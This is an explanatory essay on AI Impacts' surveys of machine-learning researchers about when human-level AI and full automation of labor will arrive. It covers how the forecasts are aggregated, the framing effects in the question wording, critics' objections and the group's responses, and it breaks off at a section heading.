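# AI Impacts' surveys of AI researchers: the criticisms and how the group responded

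## The surveys and how they turn answers into dates

AI Impacts is a small research group in Berkeley, California, that studies the future of artificial intelligence. Its best-known project is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI). The group asks researchers who have recently published at leading AI venues when machines will match human abilities, how quickly things will change after that, and how good or bad the results may be for humanity. It has run the survey in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Katja Grace has led all four surveys, as she notes in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methodology. She is a co-founder of the group and its lead researcher, according to TIME's short profile *Katja Grace*.

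The surveys have had an unusually wide audience for work of this kind. Grace reports that the paper on the 2016 wave was the 16th most discussed paper in the world in 2017. *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), AI Impacts' results page for the 2022 wave, lists articles citing that wave in The New York Times, The Economist and Bloomberg. Critics have concentrated on how the surveys produce their widely quoted figures: the answers come from the 15 to 21% of contacted researchers who replied, they shift by decades with the wording of the question, and converting them into a date takes a good deal of arithmetic.

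### The waves

Machine-learning researchers publish mostly at conferences, so AI Impacts takes its sample from conference author lists. In 2016 and 2022 it used NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems, formerly abbreviated NIPS) and ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning). In 2023 it added three conferences (ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* (JMLR).

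The last two columns of the table give the years by which the combined answers reach a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and of full automation of labor (FAOL).

| Wave | Open for answers | Authors sampled | Contacted | Respondents | HLMI, 50% | FAOL, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 3 May–28 June | NIPS and ICML, 2015 | 1,634 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 12 June–3 August | NeurIPS and ICML, 2021 | about 4,271 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
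| 2023 | 11–24 October | NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI, IJCAI and JMLR, 2022 | 18,459 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

The counts for the first wave come from Grace, Salvatier and colleagues' *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which Grace wrote with researchers at Oxford and Yale. In 2022 AI Impacts wrote to a random half of the eligible authors, because another team was surveying the rest. For 2023 the group found 20,066 email addresses, of which 1,607 failed, and it counted anyone who answered at least one question as a respondent (AI Impacts, *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2023). In 2024, 1,580 researchers answered a fourth wave, and the group reports the results in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*.

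The number of venues tripled between 2022 and 2023, which could have distorted the comparison between those waves if authors at the added venues held different views. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues checked for this in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, their October 2025 journal article on both waves. The 58% of 2023 respondents who had published at NeurIPS or ICML gave answers very similar to those of the full sample.

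### Two milestones

The survey covers dozens of narrow tasks, such as folding laundry, but the dates people quote are for two general milestones, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL). In the questionnaire for AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), HLMI exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". FAOL applies the same idea to jobs. An occupation is fully automatable when unaided machines "could be built" to do it better and more cheaply than people, and FAOL arrives when every occupation is fully automatable.

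Both definitions come with the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption." Respondents should give the date when machines could do the work, even if nobody is using them for it yet. If a machine could drive trucks better and more cheaply than any human driver in 2040, but the law kept it off the roads until 2060, the right answer for truck drivers would be 2040. Respondents should also ignore anything for which being human is itself the advantage; the questionnaire gives the example of being accepted as a jury member.

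These thresholds are demanding, since a single task at which humans remain better, or merely cheaper, is enough to postpone HLMI. For the 2016 wave, Grace and her co-authors started from a definition in an earlier survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, which required only that a machine could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. They made it stricter by requiring machines to do all tasks, and to do them better and more cheaply than humans. Grace and colleagues point out that, other things being equal, looser definitions should produce earlier dates, so the ESPAI's years are not directly comparable with those in the older surveys.

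Respondents to the HLMI question must also assume that human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption, so their dates should not account for the risk of a war or a collapse of funding, even if they think one is likely.

### Two ways of asking for a date

AI Impacts puts each timing question in two forms. For HLMI, respondents given the fixed-probabilities form estimate the number of years until there is a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that it exists. Respondents given the fixed-years form estimate the probability that it will exist in 10, 20 and 40 years. For FAOL, the longest period is 50 years. The 40-year period for HLMI began as a mistake in an earlier wave, and the group kept it so that the waves would stay comparable.

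Either way, the result is three pairs of a year and a probability. The fixed-years form produces later dates (in 2023 it put the 50% point for HLMI 34 years away, against 17 in the other form). This is a framing effect, a difference in answers caused by how a question is put rather than what it asks. Someone with a settled and consistent view would give pairs that lie on the same curve whichever form they received.

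The survey has included both forms since 2016, so they are not a response to later critics. Grace and colleagues had already seen the effect in their pilot studies. They found no clear guidance in the forecasting literature on which form gives more accurate predictions, and they averaged the two, as the later waves also do.

### Who gets which question

Most respondents see only some of the survey's questions, which the software assigns at random. In 2023, most questions went to between 5% and 50% of respondents. Half received the fixed-years form and half the fixed-probabilities form, and each person kept the same form throughout to limit confusion. Most people got the HLMI question, which received 1,714 answers, and a smaller group got the FAOL question, which received 774. Each respondent also estimated dates for four of the 39 narrow tasks, which gave roughly 250 estimates per task.

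The arrangement keeps the questionnaire short (about 15 minutes in 2022) while letting AI Impacts ask many more questions than one person would be willing to answer. It also makes framing effects measurable. Because respondents are randomly assigned a wording, a large difference between the two groups' answers is very likely due to the wording.

Each respondent was randomly assigned only some of the questions, so a question can have far fewer answers than the survey had respondents. In 2023, a reader could mistake 774 answers to one question, out of 2,778 respondents, for two thousand refusals. AI Impacts reports that an average of 96% of those who saw one of the normal questions that year answered it, and that no such question fell below 90%. Grace adds that the people who answer each question are an unbiased sample of the larger population. That is right if the population is everyone who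 took the survey, but random assignment doesn't correct for differences between the researchers who took it and those who never opened the email.

### From three answers to one curve

AI Impacts cleans the survey answers, fits a curve for each respondent, and then averages the curves. Each date it publishes is a point on that average curve, which no respondent supplied.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, a preprint by Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), describes the cleaning rules for the 2023 survey. The team removed answers that gave an event a lower probability of having happened by a later year than by an earlier one, which is impossible; 196 participants had given at least one such answer. The team also converted calendar years into years from the survey, so "2033" became 10. It replaced "never" and "infinity" with 100,000,000 years and found that the results did not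 depend on the exact number.

Next comes the fitting. For each respondent the team looks for a smooth curve F(t), the probability that the milestone has arrived within t years, that runs as close as possible to the three pairs. It takes the curve from the gamma family:

F(t) = (1/Γ(k)) ∫₀^(t/θ) x^(k−1) e^(−x) dx

Here Γ(k) is a constant that makes the curve level off at 100%. The shape k controls how the curve bends, and the scale θ stretches it along the time axis. Every gamma curve starts at zero on the day of the survey and rises towards 100%, which it can take centuries to approach. The team fits the curve by least squares, choosing the k and θ that minimize the sum of (pᵢ − F(tᵢ))² over the three pairs, where pᵢ is the probability in a pair and tᵢ is the number of years. Because the curve has only two adjustable numbers to fit three pairs, it usually misses some of the points slightly.

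Finally, the team takes the simple mean of all the respondents' curves at each year. These means form the aggregate forecast, and the headline date is the year in which that forecast crosses 50%.

In an invented example, respondent A receives the fixed-probabilities form and gives HLMI a 10% chance within 4 years, 50% within 10 and 90% within 20. A gamma curve with shape 3 and scale 3.74 comes within one percentage point of all three answers. Respondent B receives the fixed-years form and gives HLMI a 5% chance within 10 years, 15% within 20 and 40% within 40. A gamma curve with shape 2 and scale 29 fits these answers about equally well.

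| Years from survey | A's curve | B's curve | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 1% | 8% |
| 10 | 50% | 5% | 27% |
| 18 | 86% | 13% | 49% |
| 20 | 90% | 15% | 53% |
| 40 | almost 100% | 40% | 70% |
| 87 | almost 100% | 80% | 90% |

The mean crosses 50% a little after year 18, and that would be the headline date. A thinks HLMI will very probably be here by then, and B thinks it very probably will not. Their own 50% dates are 10 years for A and about 49 for B, which average 29. The mean crosses 50% earlier than that because A's answers supply nearly all the probability in the first two decades. The later part of the mean curve depends on B's answers. If B had answered 0% throughout, the mean could never have risen past 50%.

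B's 50% date of 49 years comes from extending the gamma curve past B's last answer, and the curve's formula determines how it continues. B was asked only about years up to the fortieth and never gave a probability above 40%.

Averaging the years directly, without fitting curves, would cause two problems. B gave no year for a 50% chance, so there would be nothing to average with A's answer. A few answers of "never" can also badly distort the average. Adamczewski (2024) reanalysed the 2023 data in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, which AI Impacts published on its own site. For a 90% chance of HLMI, the median (middle) raw answer was 50 years, while the mean was about 457,000 years. Averaging probabilities limits the effect of extreme answers because no probability can exceed 100%.

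### The headline dates

By this method, the 50% date for HLMI was 2061 in the 2016 wave, 2060 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023. For FAOL it was 2136, then 2164, then 2116. The HLMI date hardly changed over the first six years, so the expected wait shortened from 45 years to about 38. The date then moved 13 years earlier in the fourteen months between the 2022 and 2023 waves. The FAOL date moved 28 years later and then 48 years earlier, and in every wave it was more than sixty years after the HLMI date.

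The drop between 2022 and 2023 is too large to be explained by which researchers happened to reply. Grace and colleagues tested it among people who had the fixed-probabilities form, comparing averages in a way that discounts extreme answers. The probability of a difference that large arising by chance was 0.0001 for HLMI and about 0.005 for FAOL. The evidence for the change in FAOL between 2016 and 2022 is much weaker, since only 97 people answered that question in 2016 and 202 in 2022.

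Some of these years differ slightly between sources. AI Impacts first announced the 2022 survey's date for HLMI as 2059, but small changes to its code and data cleaning later shifted it to 2060. For FAOL in the 2016 survey, the 2024 preprint gives 2138 and the journal article gives 2136. This discrepancy probably comes from the original paper, which gives 120 years in its abstract and 122 in its main text. These differences are small compared with the uncertainty in the forecasts.

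The dates' dependence on the fitted curves matters more, and it differs between the two milestones. In 2023 the median answer to the fixed-years question on HLMI was a 50% chance within 40 years, so the 2047 date falls well inside the period respondents considered. For FAOL the median answer was a 10% chance within 50 years, the longest period on the form, while the aggregate date of 2116 is 93 years out. Respondents given the fixed-probabilities form did name distant dates themselves, with a median of 70 years for a 50% chance, but for the half given the fixed-years form, everything after 2073 is extrapolation.

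## Asking for a probability or asking for a year

Researchers who are given years and asked for probabilities (the fixed-years form) predict later dates than those who are given probabilities and asked for years (the fixed-probabilities form). In the 2023 survey, the 50% point for HLMI was 2057, or 34 years away, with the fixed-years form and 2040, or 17 years away, with the fixed-probabilities form. The published date of 2047 combines the two groups' answers.

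The 2022 wave had produced the same 17-year gap. Grace (2022), in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, gave preliminary 50% points of 46 years for the fixed-years group and 29 for the fixed-probabilities group. Each group's forecast came 12 years closer between the 2022 wave and the later one.

The best single estimate of the effect in 2016 comes from a regression by Grace and colleagues. Controlling for region, gender, seniority and citations, they found that the fixed-probabilities form shortened respondents' median waits for HLMI by about 29%. That estimate is imprecise (p = 0.044), but the team found effects of the question form in all the prediction questions it asked that year.

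### The gap in the raw answers

The 34 and 17 years are points on fitted curves, but the gap is just as clear in the respondents' raw answers. Adamczewski gives the median answer to each of the 2023 questions.

| Milestone | Fixed-probabilities form (respondents give years) | Fixed-years form (respondents give probabilities) |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 10% in 5 years, 50% in 20, 90% in 50 | 10% in 10 years, 30% in 20, 50% in 40 |
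| FAOL | 10% in 40 years, 50% in 70, 90% in 100 | 0% in 10 years, 2% in 20, 10% in 50 |

The two columns conflict for HLMI. Respondents asked when the chance would reach 50% gave a median of 20 years, but those asked for the chance within 20 years gave a median of 30%, and their median reached 50% only at the 40-year question. The fitted curves show the same doubling, from 17 years to 34.

For FAOL, the two groups' medians are closer than they look. One person could believe both the fixed-years group's 10% chance within 50 years and the fixed-probabilities group's 50% chance within 70. The groups conflict at the low end, because the fixed-probabilities group reached 10% at 40 years. A straight line between that group's 10% and 50% medians gives about 23% at 50 years, compared with the fixed-years group's 10%. Any comparison of 50% dates for FAOL depends on the extrapolated part of the fixed-years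 curves.

These medians don't represent any one person's forecast, since the middle answer at 20 years and the middle answer at 40 may come from different people. Answers also differ more between individuals than between the two forms of the question. When asked how many years it would take to reach a 50% chance of HLMI, about 15% of respondents said 7 or fewer and about 15% said 50 or more.

For some milestones, though, the form of the question still matters a great deal. Adamczewski uses the job of retail salesperson as an example. The median fixed-years respondent gave a 50% chance that machines could do the job by 2043. In the fixed-probabilities group, about 85% of respondents put the 50% date in 2043 or earlier, so the first group's median answer would be unusually late in the second group.

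### Possible causes

The gap is very unlikely to come from differences between the people who got each form, because the forms were assigned at random and the two HLMI groups had 875 and 837 people. Curve fitting can't explain it either, because the gap also appears in the raw medians.

The effect isn't limited to AI researchers. AI Impacts' *Chance date bias* (2017), a short page that gives the effect its name, reports that workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, also gave later dates in the fixed-years form. These workers were asked about AI too, so their answers can't show whether the effect would occur with a subject people know well.

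Anchoring could explain why the two forms of the question get different answers. People who are unsure of a number tend to start from one in front of them and adjust too little. A respondent with no settled view might read 10, 20 and 40 years as "soon", "later" and "much later", and assign a small, a middling and a larger probability. Given 10%, 50% and 90% instead, the same respondent might write down a short, a medium and a long wait. In both cases, the numbers in the question would strongly influence the answers. But anchoring alone doesn't explain why the fixed-years form should give later dates, because the direction of the difference would depend on the particular years and probabilities offered.

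An experiment could test this by asking some respondents about 10, 20 and 40 years and others about, say, 20, 50 and 100. If people gave similar probabilities for both lists, they would be responding more to a year's place in the list than to the year itself. Neither the paper on the 2016 wave nor the one on the 2022 and 2023 waves reports such an experiment.

The 2023 answers give little support to another possible explanation, that people avoid extreme probabilities. A respondent who is almost certain of a milestone but writes 80% will seem to expect it later than they do. But more than a quarter of the fixed-years respondents gave a 100% chance for retail salespeople by 2073, and the median for FAOL within ten years was 0%. Avoiding extremes should also have raised the low probabilities for FAOL, making its dates earlier.

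Misreading the fixed-years question may also contribute. It asks for the probability that HLMI exists by each date, so each answer should include the probability that it arrived earlier. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that HLMI arrives in the first decade, 30% in the second and 50% in the two decades after that. The correct answers are 20%, 50% and 100%. If the person enters 20%, 30% and 50%, the fitted curve will place HLMI far too late.

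Such answers add up to 100%. AI Impacts looks for them but removes them only when the same person also gave impossible, falling probabilities on another question. Grace and colleagues list 117 answers from 67 people that they removed for this reason in 2023, although a later passage in the same article counts 7 people. A respondent who misread every question but whose numbers always rose would still be in the data. Counting the remaining answers that total 100% would give a rough upper limit on how many misread answers are left.

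In an EA Forum discussion of how the 2016 forecasts had turned out, one commenter compared the two forms of the question for ten narrow tasks over a ten-year horizon. The fixed-years form gave a later forecast for five tasks, the same forecast for three and an earlier one for two. The commenter concluded that the fixed-years form often gave later forecasts, but was not convinced that it did so systematically.

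This is weak evidence either way, because each task in 2016 had only 24 to 52 respondents, or perhaps 12 to 26 per form. Among seven tasks that differ, a split at least as uneven as five to two would occur by chance about 45% of the time. The evidence on HLMI is much stronger, since it comes from hundreds of people per form and points the same way in every wave with published results by form. But the commenter's sample leaves open whether the effect is weaker for tasks that respondents expect soon.

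### Whether the respondents have a forecast to report

Critics care less about the cause of the gap than about what it implies about the answers. Scott Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023), an essay on the first two waves, begins with a narrow task from the 2016 survey, sorting images into unfamiliar classes. Respondents asked for the year by which AI would have a 50% chance of doing this said 2020, while those asked for the probability that it could do so by 2026 said 50%.

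Alexander compares this with a 2010 opinion poll in which more people supported "gays" serving in the military than "homosexuals". People with firm views would answer both versions the same way, but people without them form an opinion on the spot, and a small change of wording can change it. Many of the surveyed researchers work on things like computer vision or robot arms, and Alexander suspects they had never considered the arrival of human-level AI in these terms. Alexander bases this argument mostly on the larger gap between HLMI and FAOL, but the reasoning applies equally to the gap between asking for a probability and asking for a year.

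A former AI Impacts employee reaches a similar view in the LessWrong post *High level machine intelligence and full automation of labor*. The post puts the gap for HLMI at about 20 years in each of the first three waves, and treats this gap as the clearest evidence that most AI researchers lack clear and self-consistent predictions. Its author still thinks it is useful to know what AI researchers expect, even for readers who don't trust the predictions to be accurate.

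AI Impacts largely concedes the point about accuracy. Grace and colleagues write in their discussion of limitations that if seemingly unimportant changes to a question greatly affect the answers, even the aggregate answer to any one version is probably not an accurate guide.

The force of this criticism depends on what respondents are assumed to believe. The gap between the question forms is strong evidence against the claim that the typical researcher holds a definite probability curve for HLMI. But respondents can also hold a vaguer belief, for example that HLMI is probably decades away rather than two years or two centuries. Both 20 years and 40 years are reasonable ways to put a number on that. The questions require more precision than such a belief contains, so their wording may influence which number a respondent gives.

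Both groups' forecasts shortened by the same 12 years between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, which suggests that the answers carry some information. Respondents picking numbers with no view behind them would have had little reason to shift together. It is hard to say what that information is, though, because ChatGPT launched between the surveys, and a general change of mood would have moved both groups just as a careful reassessment would.

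If Alexander is right that the form of the question matters because people are improvising, it should matter less for respondents who have thought more about when HLMI will arrive. In 2016, 33% of respondents said they had thought about this "very little" or "a little", while 39% said "a lot" or "a great deal". The published papers don't compare the effect in these two groups. An outside researcher probably could, because the 2023 questionnaire included the same item and AI Impacts has released anonymized data.

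### Pooling the two forms

AI Impacts has not changed the questions in response to the criticism, and has asked them in both forms since 2016. According to Grace and colleagues, it used the fixed-probabilities form because recent surveys about HLMI had done so, and the fixed-years form because psychologists who study forecasting had used it.

Asking for a year, as earlier surveys had done, made a fair comparison with them possible. Their median dates for a 50% chance of something like HLMI fell between 2035 and 2050. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* compares these dates with its median fixed-probabilities answer, 2057. A comparison using only fixed-years answers would have mixed differences in opinion with differences in wording.

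AI Impacts has also been open about the gap between the two forms of the question. The journal article on the 2022 and 2023 waves has a subsection on it, and the papers on the 2016 and 2023 results each include a supplementary graph with separate HLMI curves for the two forms. Elsewhere, the results combine answers to both forms.

Each respondent answered only one form of the question, so the survey can show that two randomly chosen groups differ on average, but not how many people would contradict themselves if they answered both forms, or which answer they would keep once they noticed the conflict. A small follow-up could ask the same people both forms and have them reconcile their answers.

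For HLMI in 2023, the pooled curve is

F(t) = (875 × Fₚ(t) + 837 × Fᵧ(t)) / 1,712

where Fₚ is the average curve of the fixed-probabilities group and Fᵧ that of the fixed-years group. It reaches 50% after 24 years. At that point the fixed-probabilities group is already above 50% and the fixed-years group is below it by nearly the same amount, so 2047 is not the even-odds date of either group. It also depends on AI Impacts' choice to split respondents equally. Had everyone received the fixed-probabilities form, the headline would have been about 2040, and with only the fixed-years form it would have been about 2057.

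Pooling the answers is a sensible hedge because nobody knows which form of the question produces more reliable ones. If the right date lies between the two forms' dates, the pooled date may be closer than either; otherwise it is worse than one and better than the other. Pooling doesn't correct an error that both forms share. AI Impacts is inconsistent about whether the effect appears in the forecasting literature. The 2016 paper cites earlier work documenting it, but in *Chance date bias* the group says it hasn't seen the effect elsewhere.

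Adamczewski defends aggregation on more general grounds, arguing that combining partly similar things is a normal part of science and necessary for a useful result. Adamczewski accepts that a purist might call expert opinion "undefined or unstable" when it moves this much, and thinks the separate results should be available too.

Pooling therefore seems defensible, but the case for giving the pooled date alone is weaker. A reader who sees only "50% by 2047" can't tell that the wording could move the date to 2040 or 2057, and printing those two dates beside it would take only half a line. The confidence bands around the aggregate curve don't show the effect of wording, because they reflect how much the average might change with a different sample of researchers. They got narrower in 2023 because the sample was larger, while the gap between the dates from the two question forms stayed at 17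 years.

Comparing forecasts with outcomes may also show which form is more accurate. In mid-2016, fixed-years respondents gave the chance that AI would manage various narrow tasks within ten years. That period ended in mid-2026, so researchers can now score both forms against the same outcomes. The samples per task are small, and the form that is more accurate for folding laundry may not be more accurate for HLMI, but this would be the first direct evidence of which form is more accurate.

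### The 40-year option

The fixed-years form still includes the mistaken 40-year period. In the questionnaire from AI Impacts (2022), the options for HLMI are 10, 20 and 40 years, but the last option for occupations, FAOL and the narrow tasks is 50 years. The 2016 paper gives the years as 10, 25 and 50, which matches neither set.

AI Impacts kept the mistake so that its survey waves would remain comparable. If small changes of wording can move answers by decades, any correction risks creating a false trend. For the same reason, AI Impacts regards much of the data from a 2019 survey by Baobao Zhang and colleagues as not directly comparable with its own, because they altered many of the 2016 questions, including the definition of HLMI. The finding that both groups' forecasts moved by 12 years between 2022 and 2023 depends on keeping the wording consistent.

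The mistake does limited harm. "In 40 years" is clear to the person answering, so the HLMI responses remain valid. But the mistake makes the HLMI and FAOL questions harder to compare, because their last fixed-years answers refer to different dates. As Adamczewski points out, nobody can combine those answers without first fitting curves.

AI Impacts could have fixed the question without losing the trend by giving half of the fixed-years group the old option and half the new one in a single survey. In 2023 that would have left about 420 people with each version, close to the 461 who answered either form of the HLMI question in 2022. The split would also have provided a modest test of anchoring by showing whether a different final year changed the answers for 10 and 20 years. The team would have had one more comparison to explain, but the larger sample made the split feasible.

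### The argument for testing several wordings

The ESPAI has since become an example in disputes about other surveys. In November 2025 an EA Forum post, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, criticized a question from that panel, which surveys experts repeatedly about AI. The question asked them to match AI in 2030 to a slow, moderate or rapid scenario. Even in the slow scenario, AI handled about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. The critic thought this too ambitious for the lowest option and suspected that it would anchor respondents on fast progress.

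Another commenter had replied that the results showed no sign of such a bias. The critic answered that a survey can't measure how much a question's wording matters unless it asks at least two versions. As evidence, the critic cited the 69-year difference between the HLMI and FAOL forecasts in the ESPAI, a difference that most people had not expected.

One of the panel report's authors disputed that example, arguing that people can reasonably deny that automating all tasks is the same as automating all occupations. The author agreed that framing matters in every survey and said the panel already included framing experiments, whose results would follow. The institute also corrected a related error in its report. The question had asked what share of panelists would choose each scenario in 2030, but the report had presented the answers as the probabilities of the scenarios.

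## Automating all tasks or all occupations

Asking about occupations instead of tasks changes the answers much more than asking for a probability instead of a year, which moves the HLMI date by 17 years. Machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people should also be able to do every job, yet in each of the first three waves the forecast date for FAOL was more than sixty years later than the one for HLMI.

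| Wave | HLMI, 50% | FAOL, 50% | Gap | FAOL wait divided by HLMI wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years | 2.7 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years | 3.7 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years | 3.9 |

In 2023 the gap between the HLMI and FAOL forecasts was at its smallest in years but its largest relative to the wait for HLMI, because HLMI was forecast to be 24 years away and FAOL 93. The forecasts are much closer together for a 10% chance. In the 2023 survey, that chance was reached in 2027 for HLMI and 2037 for FAOL, a gap of 10 years, compared with 11 years in the 2016 survey.

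The direction of the gap is stranger than its size. In its notes on the 2016 results, AI Impacts pointed out that HLMI must logically come after FAOL, since human occupations are presumably a subset of all tasks. A respondent could sensibly put FAOL decades before HLMI, on the grounds that some unpaid task is harder than any job, but putting it decades after is much harder to justify. In their journal article, Grace and colleagues are a little more cautious, writing that reaching HLMI seems either to imply that FAOL has already happened or to suggest that it is close.

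The conflicting HLMI and FAOL forecasts came from different people, but differences between the groups are an unlikely cause, because in 2023 AI Impacts assigned participants to one question or the other at random. Curve fitting isn't the cause either, although much of the FAOL forecast is extrapolation. The gap also appears among respondents given the fixed-probabilities form, who wrote down the years themselves. In 2016, their median estimate of the time until a 50% chance was 40 years for HLMI and 90 for FAOL. In 2023, the medians were 20 and 70, so the gap was still 50 years.

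AI Impacts also reported a more striking comparison from the fixed-years form in 2016, where the median chance within 20 years was 10% for HLMI and 0.01% for FAOL, a thousandfold difference. That ratio is unstable, because a median so close to zero can change a hundredfold if a few people answer 1% instead of a tiny fraction of a percent. In 2023 the medians were 30% and 2%.

### Differences between the two questions

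The HLMI and FAOL questions share most of their wording. AI Impacts evidently meant FAOL as a second way to estimate the same quantity, since the FAOL block of its 2022 questionnaire is labeled "HLMI via jobs" in the survey software.

Only the HLMI question includes the assumption that science continues without major disruption. Respondents dating FAOL were free to allow for a world war or a long depression, which would push their dates back. The raw 2023 answers show how much disruption they would have had to expect. Suppose both groups held the same view of the technology, but the FAOL group also saw a probability d that some disruption would prevent automation by a given year. Then

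FAOL chance = (1 − d) × HLMI chance

Adamczewski gives mean answers of 34.7% for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) within 20 years and 12.3% for full automation of labor (FAOL). At ten years the means are 18.3% and 6.0%. For expected catastrophes to explain these gaps, the FAOL group would have had to put the probability of a catastrophe derailing AI research at about 65% within 20 years and 67% within ten.

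The missing sentence may account for some of the gap, but probably not most of it. The questions about single occupations in the same block also omit the assumption, yet the median respondent in 2016 gave truck drivers a 75% chance of being automatable within 20 years.

Respondents may instead think that a job is more than the tasks it contains. A co-author of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel report made a similar argument when a critic cited the ESPAI gap. A surgeon, for example, decides whether to operate, leads a team and answers for the result, and a respondent might doubt that machines able to do each part of the job could do all of it. The questionnaire gives this reading little support, because "every task" sets no limit on how large a task can be, and the FAOL definition refers to an occupation as "the task" that machines carry out. Still, people who measure progress with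 benchmarks may take "task" to mean something short and self-contained.

Answers to another survey question suggest that respondents don't really expect jobs to last for decades after HLMI. AI Impacts asks how likely it is that machines will be *vastly* better than humans at all professions within 30 years of HLMI. Grace and colleagues report a median answer of 50% in 2016 and 60% in 2023. Being vastly better at all professions is more than FAOL requires, so the chance of FAOL within those 30 years should be at least as high. Adding 30 years to the 2047 date for HLMI gives a rough estimate for FAOL of about 2077 at the latest, whereas the direct question about FAOL gave 2116.

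### The questions that come before FAOL

The survey opens with the HLMI question for respondents who receive it, whereas the FAOL question comes after several questions about particular occupations. Respondents first estimate when four occupations will become automatable. Before reaching the FAOL question, they also name an existing occupation that they expect to be among the last to become automatable, and estimate when that will happen.

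The median answers from 2016, published by AI Impacts, show where this sequence leads.

| Milestone | Years until a 50% chance | Chance within 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | 10 | 75% |
| Retail salesperson | 13.5 | 60% |
| Surgeon | 30 | 20% |
| AI researcher | 50 | 1% |
| Occupation named as among the last | 100 | 0% |
| FAOL | 90 | 0.01% |
| HLMI | 40 | 10% |

The answers about full automation of labor (FAOL) are nearly the same as those about the last occupation. The medians match for both a 10% chance (50 years) and a 90% chance (200 years). This is what one would expect if people stay close to the date they have just given. Someone who has written "100 years" for the last occupation can hardly write "40 years" for all of them.

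Even so, some respondents seem to have contradicted themselves from one question to the next. FAOL can't arrive before the last occupation is automatable, but the median for FAOL was ten years earlier than the median for that occupation. Consistent answers could not have produced that gap, unless a few skipped answers explain it.

Asking respondents to name a last occupation can't explain the whole gap between HLMI and FAOL, though, because they forecast a later date for automating AI researchers than for HLMI, and they do so before naming any occupation. This difference is larger in the fitted forecasts, which Grace and colleagues split by the region where respondents had been undergraduates. For those who had studied in North America, the forecasts reached a 50% probability after 74 years for HLMI, 124 for AI researchers and 169 for FAOL. For those who had studied in Asia, the figures were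 30, 109 and 104 years.

Only 97 people answered the FAOL question that year, so these groups are small, and the Asian figures put the automation of every job before the automation of one of them. But in both regions, at least half of the gap already appears for AI research alone, the occupation respondents know better than anyone. HLMI includes everything AI researchers do, so the people who were asked about "every task" apparently either didn't have their own work in mind or judged it much easier to automate than did the people who were asked about it by name.

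One plausible explanation is that "every task" doesn't prompt people to look for the hardest cases, while the FAOL questions make them do so one occupation at a time. If so, respondents should give earlier dates for FAOL when it is asked on its own, and later dates for HLMI when it follows a list of difficult tasks. AI Impacts' published accounts of the gap don't describe such a comparison.

The figures for AI researchers also count against a popular alternative, that people think about adoption when they answer the FAOL question. "Full automation of labor" does sound like a world in which nobody works. Even specialists describe it that way: Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review published by the research organization RAND, write that FAOL requires "economic deployment" as well as capability. (Language models did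 most of the drafting of that review, with people directing and checking it, so the slip may say little about how human respondents read the question.)

To prevent this reading, the questionnaire includes instructions to consider feasibility and not adoption, two for FAOL respondents and one for HLMI respondents. If people had ignored these instructions, the latest dates should have gone to jobs that law and custom protect. But the median for surgeons, who need a license and their patients' trust, was 20 years earlier than the median for AI researchers, who need neither. Respondents may still have considered adoption when they chose a last occupation. They typed in its name, so someone could check how many chose jobs such as priest or politician, where people may want a human.

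### AI Impacts' response

AI Impacts designed its survey from the start to ask about human-level AI in several ways. It explained in 2016 that it wanted "to reduce noise from unknown framing biases". It asked about HLMI directly, asked about FAOL at the end of the occupation questions, and used a third, indirect method. It has kept HLMI and FAOL since. In the survey's FAQ, AI Impacts gives a general reason for keeping all the framings, which is that earlier waves showed that answers are sensitive to framing.

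The reporting of the results has changed more than the questions. The 2017 paper by Grace and colleagues on the first wave gives both estimates, 45 and 120 years, in its abstract, and calls the questions "logically similar" without trying to explain the difference. AI Impacts offered an explanation in a June 2017 blog post, saying there seemed to be a large framing effect between them. In its summary of the 2022 results, AI Impacts gave only the HLMI date and noted in parentheses that it had left out the "conceptually similar" questions about FAOL.

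In their 2024 preprint, Grace and colleagues restored both dates to the abstract and discussed the gap between them. The journal version has a subsection on the gap, in which they call it surprising and write that they do not know what causes it. They suggest that participants may see tasks and occupations as less closely connected than the definitions imply, and they name the assumption about science and the preceding occupation questions as other possible causes.

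Scott Alexander emphasized the gap in 2023, shortly before the preprint appeared. AI Impacts doesn't say whether this influenced the new discussion, and the group had already described the problem six years earlier.

AI Impacts was honest in admitting that it could not explain the gap, but it was well placed to find out more. Both blocks of the 2022 questionnaire end with optional boxes where respondents can explain how they interpreted the questions and what they considered. AI Impacts also developed its questions by having trial respondents think aloud while taking the survey, which is a good way to learn what people picture when they read "every task". The journal article's discussion of the gap uses neither source and mentions no follow-up interviews.

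AI Impacts also did not make the two blocks more alike. In both 2022 and 2023, the FAOL block lacked the assumption about science, and the occupation questions came first. According to the FAQ, written after the 2024 wave, the questions have been almost entirely identical every year.

Keeping the questions identical makes it easier to compare survey waves, but the 2023 sample was large enough to give some respondents the old questions and test changes on others. The 774 people who answered the FAOL question could have been split into four groups of about 190: one with the old block, one with the assumption added, one without the occupation questions, and one with both changes. The group with the old block would have been nearly as large as the whole 2022 FAOL sample of 202.

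### Discounting one date or both

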